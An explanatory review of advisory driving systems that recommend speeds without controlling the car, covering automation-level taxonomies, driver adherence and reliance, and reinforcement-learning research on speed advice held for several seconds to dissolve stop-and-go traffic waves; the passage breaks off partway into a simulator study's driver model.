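# Advisory driving systems: AI that recommends actions and leaves the human driver in control

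## What it means for a car to advise its driver

An advisory driving system recommends actions to a car's driver or warns of danger, but cannot itself steer, brake or accelerate. Examples include a navigation app that proposes the next exit, a display that shows a target speed, and a chime that sounds when the car drifts over a lane marking. Researchers have proposed such systems as an intermediate option between driving without help and cars that drive themselves.

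Take a driver doing 110 km/h on a motorway. Round the next bend, out of sight, the traffic has slowed to 40. This can go five ways:

1. The car gives no help. The driver comes round the bend, sees brake lights and brakes.
2. A voice or a display gives a message before the bend: slow to 70. The driver slows down, or doesn't.
3. The car brakes by itself. A driver who thinks this is wrong can press the accelerator hard, and the braking stops.
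4. The car has been steering and keeping its own speed for half an hour, and it slows for the queue as part of that. The human in the driver's seat has to watch and stay ready to step in.
5. The car has no human driver. The people inside are passengers and may be asleep.

A car advises its driver when it gives a message such as "slow to 70" and leaves the driver to change the speed. If the car changes its own speed, it has a controlling system, even if the driver can overrule it. Anything the driver does to overrule the system is an override. In supervised automation, the car steers and controls its speed continuously while a human watches.

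Advisory and controlling systems differ most clearly when the driver does nothing. A driver who ignores advice keeps driving as they would have without it, which researchers call baseline behaviour. In a car that brakes by itself, a driver who does nothing accepts the car's action, whether it is right or wrong. Inattention therefore wastes good advice, but it also lets a controlling system's mistakes take effect. Much of the argument about advisory systems concerns this tradeoff.

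### Deciding and acting

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the work of operating remote-controlled undersea vehicles fitted with mechanical arms, and ranked possible divisions of labour in ten levels. Later authors have reworded the levels a little. The driving examples below are only illustrations.

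| Level | What the computer does | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts | Driving by eye |
| 2 | Shows a full set of options | A map with every route on it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three routes with travel times |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Slow to 70" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | A lane change that starts when the driver taps the indicator |
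| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time | A lane change that starts after a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Emergency braking, then a dashboard message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Brake corrections visible only in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Brake corrections, with a light for the large ones |
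| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | A car with no human driver |

Advice covers levels 2 to 4. At level 5, the driver still has to approve the action, but the machine must be connected to the steering and brakes, which introduces everything that can go wrong with such a connection.

Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The scale has only one dimension, with each step up meaning more machine and less human, but real systems automate some parts of a task more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by splitting any task into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

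On the motorway, acquiring means detecting that cars beyond the bend are moving at 40. Analysing means working out that the driver will reach them in, say, twenty seconds. Deciding means choosing a target speed of 70, and acting means pressing the brake. A bare warning ("slow traffic ahead") automates the acquiring and analysing. A recommendation ("slow to 70") also automates the deciding but leaves the acting to the driver. Automatic emergency braking automates all four for a second or two.

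With ordinary cruise control, the driver chooses a speed and the car maintains it. An advisory system reverses these roles by recommending what to do and leaving the driver to do it. Both are "partial automation" and might sit side by side on a one-dimensional scale, but the driver's task is very different in each.

Advice does not fully automate deciding, because the driver still decides whether to follow it. But it changes the decision from working out a sensible speed to checking whether a recommended speed of 70 is acceptable. As Parasuraman and his co-authors point out more generally, automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

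### The SAE levels

Most discussion of automated cars uses another scale, the six levels of driving automation defined in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. At level 0 the car has no driving automation. At level 1 it provides continuous help with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. At level 3 the car drives but a human must take over on request. At level 4 it needs no human within a limited service area, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

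*Levels of Automation*, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the human's job at levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor." A handout from PAVE (2026), a public education campaign on automated vehicles, likewise says that a person using driver support features is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.

Advice fits awkwardly into this scheme. SAE International excludes systems that inform, alert or warn about hazards from the taxonomy because they neither automate any part of the driving task nor change the driver's role in it. The same reasoning seems to cover a recommended speed, although that is not strictly a hazard warning. Automatic emergency braking is also excluded, because it acts only for a moment and the taxonomy deals with sustained automation. However, the popular chart reproduced in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*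 (2022) gives blind spot warning, lane departure warning and automatic emergency braking as examples of level 0. This is compatible with the exclusions, since a car with only these features has no sustained driving automation and is therefore at level 0.

The SAE scale sorts features by how much of the driving they do continuously, so an advisory system is level 0. Level 0 also includes systems that can brake hard on their own, so the scale is the wrong tool for separating systems that recommend actions from systems that take them.

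Some research on advice uses the scale differently. *Lessons in Cooperation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the advisory systems that carmakers build into their vehicles as SAE level 2. This is loose at best, because the level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment. A speed recommendation does not become level 2 because the car can also steer itself. In the paper's own driving simulator, the system marked a target speed on the speedometer and the participant worked the controls, which is level 0 on any reading. The label matters because much of the research on level 2 concerns people who supervise while the car steers and controls its speed, and whose attention tends to drift. Those findings may not apply to people who are doing the driving.

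The phrase "in the loop" is also used inconsistently. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) reports the discussions of a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, whose members disagreed fundamentally about what the loop was. Some authors consider a driver out of the loop as soon as they let go of the wheel and pedals. Others use the phrase for a driver who has stopped monitoring the road, and some of the literature links it to daydreaming. The group therefore treated physical control and monitoring as separate questions. Under its definitions, a driver who controls the car and watches the road is in the loop, one who only watches is on the loop, and one who does not watch is out of the loop.

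In those terms, a driver who receives advice is in the loop, while a driver who supervises automation is on the loop. These are very different jobs, but an assurance that "a human stays in the loop" could describe either.

### The case for advice

Most of the papers first argue for advisory systems on cost. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes remedies for congestion ranging from road signs to fleets of self-driving cars. It calls self-driving cars arguably the most efficient remedy, because a computer follows its program exactly, but says that they carry significant safety risks and that many schemes for partly automated cars need an expensive central network to track vehicles. Advice needs one car, its existing sensors and a human driver. For many purposes, a smartphone might be enough.

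*Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly presents real-time guidance to human drivers as a viable and cheap near-term alternative to automated vehicles. It calls this "advisory autonomy", a term from research on smoothing traffic. *Lessons in Cooperation* (Hasan and colleagues) adds that advice could matter most in developing countries with large driving populations, where self-driving cars are likely to arrive late. These arguments are stronger the longer driverless cars take to arrive, and they weaken wherever those cars become common.

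A more durable argument is that the driver can reject the machine's mistakes before the car acts on them. Collision-avoidance equipment has long told airline pilots to climb or descend, and Hasan and colleagues cite this as a precedent for advice that allows for imperfect human execution. In the simulator study behind *Lessons in Cooperation*, the researchers told every participant to ignore any advice that would lead to unsafe driving. A self-driving car has no such check unless its own system provides one.

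The value of the driver's filtering depends on how good the system is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 990 are right and would each bring one unit of benefit if followed, while 10 are wrong and would each do 50 units of harm. A car that acts on all of them gains 990 units and loses 500, for a net benefit of 490. If a driver instead follows 70% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 693 but the loss falls to 100, so the net benefit rises to 593.

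If the machine improves until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and the driver behaves as before, the net benefit is 949 for the car that acts and about 689 for the advised driver. In general, advice beats control when the harm that drivers prevent by rejecting bad recommendations exceeds the benefit they lose by rejecting good ones. This calculation leaves out delay and distraction, which count against advice, and the possibility of a well-timed override, which counts in favour of control. It still suggests that advice suits an immature machine, and that every improvement in the machine makes it less worthwhile to have a human screen its recommendations.

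Drivers also can't filter out mistakes they don't recognise. Advice to speed up with a lorry ten metres ahead is easy to reject. But if the system recommends 70 because of a queue two kilometres away, the driver can't tell whether the advice has a good reason behind it or comes from a software fault. Drivers will probably catch advice that is immediately dangerous but not advice that is merely useless.

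Proponents also argue that a driver who keeps driving stays practised and responsible. Some older research supports the claim about practice. Merat and colleagues describe research from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft handled, and recovered less well, than those who had stayed in it. They caution, though, that people commonly suggest the same of drivers without concrete evidence. Responsibility distinguishes advisory systems less than it seems to, since NHTSA also holds the driver fully responsible at level 2. With an advisory system, however, the responsible person also operates the controls. That seems fairer than blaming someone for failing to interrupt a machine, at least as long as the driver weighs the advice and does not just obey it.

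Finally, people may accept advice from a system they would not allow to control the car. The best evidence comes from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify the results. Drivers are completely free to modify the advice they receive, so this finding suggests that they should accept it easily. But forecasting at a desk lacks the physical danger of driving, and drivers who are willing to have a system in the car may not do what it recommends.

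### The doubts

One objection to advisory systems is that people ignore advice. Hasan and colleagues, who favour these systems, observe that drivers tend to ignore speed signs, which are also a form of advice, and break posted limits on purpose. They reply that in-car systems such as navigation are more popular and that drivers do rely on them. That may be so, but drivers have a reason to follow a route because they want to reach their destination, and they get no such reward for slowing down to benefit the traffic behind them.

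Studies of advisory driving systems need to separate adherence from reliance. Adherence, which many papers call compliance, is how often or how closely a driver does what the system recommends. Reliance is assuming that all is well because the system is silent or is handling matters. The distinction goes back to Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, and a driver can easily show one without the other. Someone who brakes at every collision warning but still checks the road constantly shows high adherence and low reliance. The reverse is about the worst combination, as when a driver dismisses the warnings as a nuisance but looks at a phone because none has sounded.

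Both terms describe what people do and, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out, imply nothing about a cause such as trust. Both also require a comparison with baseline behaviour. A driver who would have held 70 anyway adheres to the advice "70" only in a trivial sense.

The arithmetic of rare events pushes adherence and reliance in opposite directions. What a sensible driver wants to know on hearing an alarm is the chance that the hazard is real:

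P(hazard | alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The hit rate is the share of real hazards that set off the alarm, and the base rate is how common hazards are. A very good detector might catch 95% of hazards and give a false alarm in only 1% of safe moments. If one moment in 1,000 is hazardous, then 100,000 moments include 100 hazards, which produce 95 true alarms, and 99,900 safe moments, which produce 999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. The system stays silent for nearly 99,000 moments, and only 5 of those are hazardous. The driver therefore has good statistical grounds to doubt the alarm and trust the silence, and may come to treat alarms as a nuisance and look at a phone when there are none.

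People do respond roughly this way. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), more false alarms reduce adherence (the "cry-wolf" effect), and more misses reduce reliance. In cars the evidence is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites simulator studies in which false alarms lowered adherence or slowed reactions to real emergencies, but others in which adherence hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

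Other drivers follow advice they should reject. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself, which can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a danger the machine has not flagged. Complacency, a related problem, means monitoring an automated system less than one should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. This weakens the filter argument, because people check a better adviser less carefully and so have a good chance of missing its rare mistakes.

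Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when the algorithm does better overall. A driver who has followed one silly recommendation may therefore stop using the system. However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and that much of the contrary evidence comes from matters of taste, such as books and jokes, or from people who had just watched an algorithm fail. Neither study involved driving, but together they give reason to expect adherence to change as drivers gain experience with the system, so a single simulator session is a poor guide to what drivers will do after a year.

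Advice also takes up attention. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that when two tasks compete for the same mental resources, workload rises and responses get worse. To read a number on the speedometer, for example, the driver has to look away from the road. The paper also notes that an early alert gives the driver more time to prepare but is more likely to become a false alarm, because the threat has more time to disappear.

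A late alert may leave the driver too little time to react. At 110 km/h a car travels about 30 metres every second while the driver notices the message, understands it, agrees with it and moves a foot. Cho and colleagues cite a finding that people need at least five to eight seconds to take over properly from an automated car. An advised driver already has the controls and should be faster, but will still be slower than a circuit that triggers the brakes.

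How much a delay in advice matters depends on the driving task. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested loops. In the innermost loop, drivers steer, brake and accelerate within milliseconds to seconds. In the middle one, they plan manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and in the outermost, they choose a route over minutes to hours. Advice about a route can still be useful if it arrives a minute late, but a delay of one second can make advice to brake for a child in the road useless. Cho and colleagues want human drivers to match automated cars on the average speed and throughput of traffic as a whole, but concede that automated cars react better to abrupt braking.

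## Learned speed advice that smooths stop-and-go traffic

Smoothing heavy traffic requires slower, gentler speed changes than emergency braking, so a human driver has time to follow advice. Researchers at MIT and their collaborators want to remove stop-and-go waves, which are slowdowns that travel backwards through dense traffic without any obstacle causing them. They have used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, to work out how one driver should drive so that traffic flows better for everyone else.

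### How a wave forms

In dense traffic, small fluctuations in speed compound until several cars have to stop, as Sridhar and Wu explain in *Learning to Dissipate Traffic Jams with Piecewise Constant Control* (2021). In light traffic, the gaps between cars absorb slight braking. In a line of cars simulated by Molnar, Hopka and colleagues (2023), a slowdown by the first car grows because each human driver behind it tends to overreact and slow down more than the driver in front did.

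Researchers often study stop-and-go traffic on a ring road, a circular single-lane track with no junctions or lane changes that could cause it. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which drivers followed one another around a ring and stop-and-go waves still formed.

Most of the simulations described below use the intelligent driver model, a formula for how a driver speeds up or slows down behind another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000:

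dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

- v is the driver's speed, and dv/dt is the acceleration.
- v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- s is the gap to the car ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants.
- s₀ is the smallest gap the driver accepts at a standstill.
- T is the time headway, the number of seconds the driver likes to stay behind the car ahead.
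- Δv is the closing speed, meaning the driver's speed minus the leader's.
- a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

The v₀ term makes the driver ease off near the desired speed. The s\* term makes the driver brake when the gap is too short, and s\* grows when the driver is catching up with the car ahead.

Cho and colleagues simulate 22 cars on a 250-metre ring, with a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s², v₀ = 30 m/s, s₀ = 2 m and T = 1 s. If each car is 5 metres long, even spacing leaves gaps of about 6.4 metres, and the formula gives a steady speed of about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). If one car then slows by 1 m/s, the driver behind wants a gap of 8.2 metres but has only 6.4, and so brakes at about 0.6 m/s². Because slowing takes time, the follower gets too close and must then drive more slowly than the leader did to restore the gap. The next driver faces a larger drop in speed,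 and the pattern repeats around the ring.

With no advice, the simulated cars on this ring average 3.8 m/s. Perfectly even flow would raise that average by only about 15%.

### One steady car

A car can damp a stop-and-go wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. When the car in front accelerates out of a slowdown, the steady car doesn't chase it, and a gap opens. When the car in front brakes for the next slowdown, the gap lets the steady car brake more gently. The steady car covers the same distance in the same time, but the cars behind it have much smaller speed changes to react to.

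Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with real cars on a 260-metre ring. They asked the drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and to put an emphasis on catching up whenever a gap opened. After a wave had formed, a single car changed how it drove. The experiment had three runs:

- In run A, a computer controlled the car's speed. An outside observer supplied the target, and the program slowed the car when the gap became too short.
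- In run B, a trained human driver did the same job without automation.
- In run C, a computer controlled the speed again, but it worked out the target from the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds.

The table compares the period when the wave was present with the best period after the car changed its driving.

| Run | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
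| A: computer, outside target | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B: human, outside target | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C: computer, own target | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Run B is the most relevant to advisory systems because the driver was following advice. The observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap and told the driver to hold 14 miles per hour unless safety required less. After 90 seconds the observer raised this to 16, and the driver held that speed for another 98 seconds. The two instructions halved the variation in speed. When the driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, the wave returned and fuel use rose almost to its old level.

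The human did roughly as well as the computer in run C and clearly worse than the computer in run A. The exact differences are weak evidence, because the table has only one run of each kind and the wave in run B was weaker to begin with. The run shows that a human can do the job, but the driver was a co-author of the paper with extensive practice at driving this way, so we can't tell from it how well an ordinary commuter would do.

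The target speed also had to be right. In run A, traffic was smoothest at a target of 7.5 m/s. Raising it to 8 m/s, a change of less than 2 km/h, brought the wave back because the target was then faster than the traffic allowed. A driver reading an ordinary speedometer could easily be off by that much.

The instruction to close gaps is another reason for caution. It sensibly stopped the other drivers from smoothing the wave themselves, but some real drivers do leave gaps in heavy traffic. The ring also prevented lane changes. Stern and colleagues note that on a motorway a large gap may attract other cars, and every car that cuts in can start a new disturbance.

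*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes part of a later experiment with 100 automated vehicles on a real motorway, the I-24 near Nashville. One vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. A control system set that vehicle's speed, so the result supports the idea that one steady car can smooth traffic but leaves open whether drivers can do the same by following advice.

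### Holding each recommendation for several seconds

In Stern's experiment, the computer could send the car a new command 20 times a second, and simulated self-driving cars typically choose a new action 10 times a second. No human can follow instructions that change that fast.

In *Piecewise Constant Policies for Human-Compatible Congestion Mitigation*, Sridhar and Wu (2021) proposed holding each recommendation for a fixed time, called the hold duration δ. A policy is a rule that maps the observed situation to a recommendation, and a piecewise-constant policy can change its recommendation only every δ seconds. Hasan and colleagues explain that the hold is meant to give drivers time to move from one recommended action to the next.

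*PeRP* (2023), an earlier paper on advice of this kind, estimates that time at about two to three seconds. Sridhar and Wu use the figure for taking over from an automated car, five to eight seconds, which is a harder standard for the policy to meet.

Training such a policy requires a decision process with four parts:

- The state is what the system observes. On the ring this is the car's own speed, the leader's speed and the gap between them.
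- The action is the recommendation, either a target speed or an acceleration. Cho and colleagues allow ten target speeds between zero and the speed limit, or any acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction.
- The reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible. It can be the average speed of all the cars or just the speed of the advised car.
- The hold duration δ fixes when the system may observe the state again and change its recommendation.

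The policy begins with more or less arbitrary recommendations. The training program runs the simulation many times, each time adding up the reward and adjusting the policy to make higher-reward recommendations more likely.

An example with invented but physically consistent numbers shows how the advice might work on the 250-metre ring with a hold of five seconds. The advised car is doing 3 m/s, the car ahead is doing 5 m/s, and the gap between them is 8 metres. Without advice, a driver in the intelligent driver model would accelerate at 0.9 m/s². The system instead recommends a speed of 4.4 m/s. The driver takes two seconds to respond, speeds up gently and then holds that speed. Meanwhile, the car ahead reaches the next slowdown and brakes to 2 m/s. After five seconds, the gap has grown to nearly 12 metres.

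The system now detects the car travelling at 4.4 m/s behind a leader at 2 m/s and recommends 3.3 m/s. The driver again takes two seconds to respond, then slows a little. By the time the leader has accelerated back to 5 m/s, the gap has shrunk to about 5.5 metres. The leader's speed has varied by 3 m/s, but the advised car's has varied by only 1.1 m/s since it reached the first target, so the driver behind it has a much smaller slowdown to amplify.

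The long hold can leave outdated advice on the display. If the leader had stopped abruptly one second after the first message, the display would have kept recommending 4.4 m/s for another four seconds, and the driver would have had to ignore it.

Cho and colleagues credit Sridhar and Wu with showing in simulation that the hold could reach 24 seconds on a single-lane ring without any loss of performance. Sridhar and Wu's follow-up paper gives a lower figure for the earlier work, reporting success with holds of up to 14 seconds (140 steps of 0.1 seconds). Both figures are comfortably longer than the time a driver needs.

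The finding is less surprising given that the ring suits long holds. In *Towards Co-operative Congestion Mitigation* (2023), Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that target-speed advice has a trivial solution there, which is why Sridhar and Wu recommended accelerations instead. Drivers on the ring do best to settle at the one speed that suits the traffic and stay there, so the same message can stay on the display indefinitely, much as Stern's driver held 16 miles per hour for 98 seconds. On a road where traffic joins, leaves and changes lane, the right speed keeps changing.

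Sridhar and Wu's follow-up made the problem harder by starting the advice only after a severe jam had formed. The simulated cars started in two clusters so that strong waves built up, and a policy then advised one of the 22 cars. The policy was rewarded only for that car's speed. Without advice, the cars averaged 3.45 m/s. A policy that could change its action every tenth of a second raised the average to 4.3 m/s and eliminated the waves. Holding each action for up to five seconds kept the average above 4.2 m/s, and holding it for up to ten seconds kept the average above 4.0 m/s. Minor waves remained with an eight-second hold.

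So longer holds reduced performance once there was a real jam, but only modestly within the range that suits human drivers. These figures are also favourable, since Sridhar and Wu report the best model they trained for each setting.

The success of the selfish reward suggests that drivers might benefit from advice that also helps everyone else. But the ring guarantees some of this overlap between individual and shared benefit, because cars can't overtake and so none can stay faster than the rest for long. On an open road, the advised driver may lose out as others fill the gap ahead.

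### Why a hold can be too long

Speed advice can make a driver's error worse if too much time passes between updates. Suppose a system measures how much too fast a car is going and tells the driver to shed 40% of that excess every second until the next message. A car that starts 1 m/s too fast reaches the right speed after two and a half seconds. If the next message comes after four seconds, the car is 0.6 m/s too slow, which is still an improvement. If it comes after six, the car is 1.4 m/s too slow, and each later correction overshoots by more. Errors shrink only if messages come less than five seconds apart. Gentler advice, to shed 20% a second, would double this limit.

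In traffic, other drivers amplify disturbances on their own, and advice that is too gentle can't offset this. In *Integrated Analysis of Coarse-Grained Guidance for Traffic Flow Stability*, Li, Dong and Wu (2023) worked out how these effects combine. They modelled 20 cars on a 400-metre ring at an average of 15 m/s (54 km/h), with one car receiving acceleration advice. The other drivers follow the optimal velocity model, in which each driver aims for a speed that depends on the gap ahead and also responds to changes in that gap.

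Their first method uses a Lyapunov function. This is a single number that combines every car's deviation from even flow and equals zero only when traffic is perfectly even. If it always falls, the traffic must settle down. Li and colleagues start with advice that updates continuously and makes the number fall. They then calculate how much error a hold can introduce before the number might start to rise. The result is a limit on the hold:

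δ ≤ c · σ_min(Q) / [σ_max(P) · (σ_max(A) + σ_max(A₁))²]

A, A₁, Q and P are matrices (tables of numbers). A describes how disturbances develop without advice, and A₁ describes the corrections that the advice makes. Q describes how quickly the Lyapunov function falls when the advice updates continuously, and P holds the function's weights for the deviations. σ_max and σ_min measure the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a set of deviations, and c is an unspecified constant.

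Unstable traffic makes A larger, which shortens the permitted hold. Stronger advice makes traffic settle faster when the advice is updated continuously, but it also makes A₁ larger, so each outdated correction does more damage.

The formula shows what lengthens or shortens the hold, but it can't give the limit in seconds because the constant is unknown and some steps in the proof are very cautious. The second method, Lyapunov-Krasovskii analysis, adds a term for how much the traffic has been changing since the last update. It gives limits in seconds that generally match the simulations closely, but it doesn't account for collisions, so the limits are too optimistic when traffic is very unstable.

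In simulation, the limit was 1.66 seconds with a standard controller designed for continuous updates. Li and colleagues then looked at what moved it:

- Cutting the strength of the advice to a fifth raised the limit to 4.78 seconds. Cutting it to one two-hundredth brought the limit back down to 2.84, because the advice was now too weak.
- Designing the controller for held actions from the start, with the Lyapunov-Krasovskii method, gave a limit of 4.55 seconds.
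- Raising the top speed that drivers aim for from 25 to 60 m/s cut the limit from two seconds to zero, because drivers then reacted more sharply to small changes in the gap.
- Other drivers who paid more attention to the speed of the car ahead made longer holds possible.
- A delay in the advised driver's reaction shortened the limit in proportion to the delay.

Even the best of these limits falls just short of the five to eight seconds that Sridhar and Wu wanted. Li and colleagues caution that the two lines of work are not directly comparable, because Sridhar and Wu measured average speed while Li's group looked for worst-case stability. A policy can raise the average speed and still leave small waves, as the eight-second hold did in the severe jam. Traffic also moved much faster in Li's model.

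The controllers in Li's analysis use the position and speed of every car on the ring, and the one designed for held actions gives the most weight to the spacing of a car several places ahead. A phone or an ordinary car's sensors couldn't supply that information, so these limits apply to a better-informed adviser than most drivers are likely to have.

### Training for many different holds

Drivers differ in how often they can take a new instruction, so Cho and colleagues wanted a policy for every hold length (the time between instructions) from 0.1 to 40 seconds. The obvious approach is to train each policy separately. The best way to advise a driver every 10 seconds can hardly differ much from the best way every 11, so the results should change smoothly as the hold length increases.

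Instead, training worked at some holds and failed at others, with no clear pattern. Reinforcement learning is often brittle in this way, because a policy can settle early into mediocre behaviour and never improve. Short holds also make it harder to learn which decisions mattered, because a 1,000-second run contains 10,000 decisions at a hold of 0.1 seconds and only 25 at a hold of 40 seconds.

Cho and colleagues showed that much of the problem lay in the training. They tested every policy they had trained at every hold, including holds it had not been trained on. On a simulated motorway with a slip road, speed advice produced an average speed of 6.30 m/s when each hold used the policy that performed best at it, and 4.99 m/s when each hold used the policy trained for it. Good policies therefore existed for many of the holds at which direct training had failed.

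Training and testing a separate policy for every hold takes a lot of computation. Temporal transfer learning instead chooses a few holds to train on and reuses those policies for the rest. It assumes that a policy loses performance in proportion to the difference between the hold it was trained for and the hold the driver uses, and that equally good results are possible at every hold.

Under these assumptions, choosing which holds to train on is a problem of covering a line. For a range of 0 to 40 seconds, the greedy version of the method starts in the middle, at 20. That policy does worst on holds near 0 and 40, so the next choices are about 7 and 33 seconds, each a third of the way from an end to the middle. The method continues until it has covered the range well enough or used up its training budget. A second version, called coarse-to-fine, requires the budget in advance and spaces the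 holds evenly. With seven policies, it trains at about 37, 31, 26, 20, 14, 9 and 3 seconds. Both versions then assign each hold the trained policy that performs best on it.

The tests covered three roads. The system advised one car in 22 on the ring, and one in ten on the motorway with a slip road and at a junction with traffic lights. The table gives average speeds in metres per second over the whole range of holds, with 15 trained policies for each of the three selection methods.

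| Road and type of advice | No advice | Separate policy for each hold | Greedy | Coarse-to-fine | Random choice of holds | Every policy tried at every hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, acceleration | 3.80 | 3.84 | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| Ring, speed | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.40 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.41 |
| Slip road, acceleration | 3.95 | 4.24 | 5.19 | 5.20 | 5.09 | 5.48 |
| Slip road, speed | 3.95 | 4.99 | 6.25 | 5.56 | 6.03 | 6.30 |
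| Traffic lights, acceleration | 6.84 | 6.86 | 7.71 | 7.71 | 7.71 | 7.71 |
| Traffic lights, speed | 6.84 | 7.69 | 7.71 | 7.71 | 7.71 | 7.71 |

With speed advice and the greedy method, traffic moved about 16% faster on the ring, 58% faster at the slip road and 13% faster at the lights than it did without advice. Reusing policies clearly worked better than training a separate policy for each hold, especially at the slip road.

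The evidence for choosing the holds methodically rather than at random is weaker. At the slip road with speed advice, random choice beat the coarse-to-fine method at every budget tested. It also beat the greedy method with five policies (5.70 against 5.19 m/s) and ten (5.87 against 5.54 m/s), and did worse than it only with fifteen. One of the method's assumptions fails at the slip road, because performance there tends to fall as holds get longer. At the traffic lights the choice hardly matters, because with speed advice a single well-trained policy was enough for every hold. Most of the benefit seems to come from having several policies and picking the best one.

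Speed advice did at least as well as acceleration advice on every road. Drivers can settle at an advised speed, but they keep getting faster or slower if they hold an advised acceleration. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is barely noticeable for a tenth of a second, but over ten seconds it adds 5 m/s, which is more than the average speed of traffic on the ring. Drivers also have a speedometer but no accelerometer. However, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that drivers tend to treat a target speed like a speed limit and exceed it.

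These figures are averages over holds from a fraction of a second to 40 seconds, so they don't show the benefit at the five to eight seconds that might suit a person. They also come from simulated drivers. The advice still worked when Cho and colleagues varied how hard those drivers could accelerate and brake, and in another test where a few drivers stopped suddenly at random. But these tests changed how drivers behave in general, and the advised driver still followed the advice.

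### Drivers who respond late or imprecisely

According to Hasan and colleagues, Sridhar and Wu's original training assumed that the simulated driver follows all advice immediately and exactly. When Sridhar and Wu tested the policies, they let the driver move gradually towards the recommended action. In the severe-jam study, the advised car could also miss its target speed when safety required it. Neither change accounts for drivers who are slow to notice a message or careless about matching the advised speed.

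Kim, Cho and Wu (2025) studied two driver errors in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Advisories Under Driving Compliance Errors*: response delay, the time before the driver acts on the advice, and speed deviation, the difference between the recommended speed and the speed the driver holds. They found that performance deteriorates sharply when such errors are present.

The delay takes up the same amount of time in every hold, so a driver who needs two seconds to respond spends 40% of a five-second hold following the previous recommendation. A longer hold reduces that share, but the advice is older by the time it changes. Li's analysis also limits this remedy, since a longer delay reduces the longest hold that keeps traffic stable. Li and colleagues found that errors of a fixed size in how hard drivers accelerate have a milder effect. Traffic still calms down, but it keeps fluctuating within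 a band around even flow, and the band widens in proportion to the error.

Kim and colleagues responded by including the errors in training. Their method, domain randomization, varies the simulated conditions from run to run, exposing the policy to many kinds of imperfect driver. The policy therefore has to learn advice that still works when it arrives late or the driver misses the target. A policy trained only with perfect drivers may instead learn to rely on precise timing. Under these errors, the robust policies achieved up to 2.2 times the average speed of policies trained without them.

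That difference is very large, probably as much because the ordinary policies did badly as because the robust ones did well. On Cho's three roads, even the best advice never raised average speed to more than 1.6 times its level without advice. If a gap of 2.2 times appeared on roads like those, the ordinary policy would have left traffic slower than it was without advice. The comparison is only indicative, because the road and the traffic may have been different. But it means that perfect adherence is a serious assumption, and that the gains in the table above are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

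Delay and imprecision are easier to account for because they come from drivers who are trying to follow the advice. Modeling drivers who choose to ignore some of it requires a different theory. Only tests with people can show how large any of these errors are.

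## How human drivers responded to learned speed advice

In 2024, Hasan and colleagues at the University of Illinois and MIT tested learned speed advice on 16 people in a driving simulator. The researchers had first revised the advice to suit drivers who respond late or imprecisely. With the revised advice, participants drove faster through simulated congestion but didn't rate it easier to use. Their ratings depended much more on how long each recommendation stayed on the display, and in interviews they gave many reasons for ignoring the advice.

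### A simulated driver who follows advice badly

Training the software takes far more driving than volunteers could supply, so the researchers built a simulated driver with some human faults. At time t, this driver aims for the speed

driver(t) = advice(t − σ) + m + k

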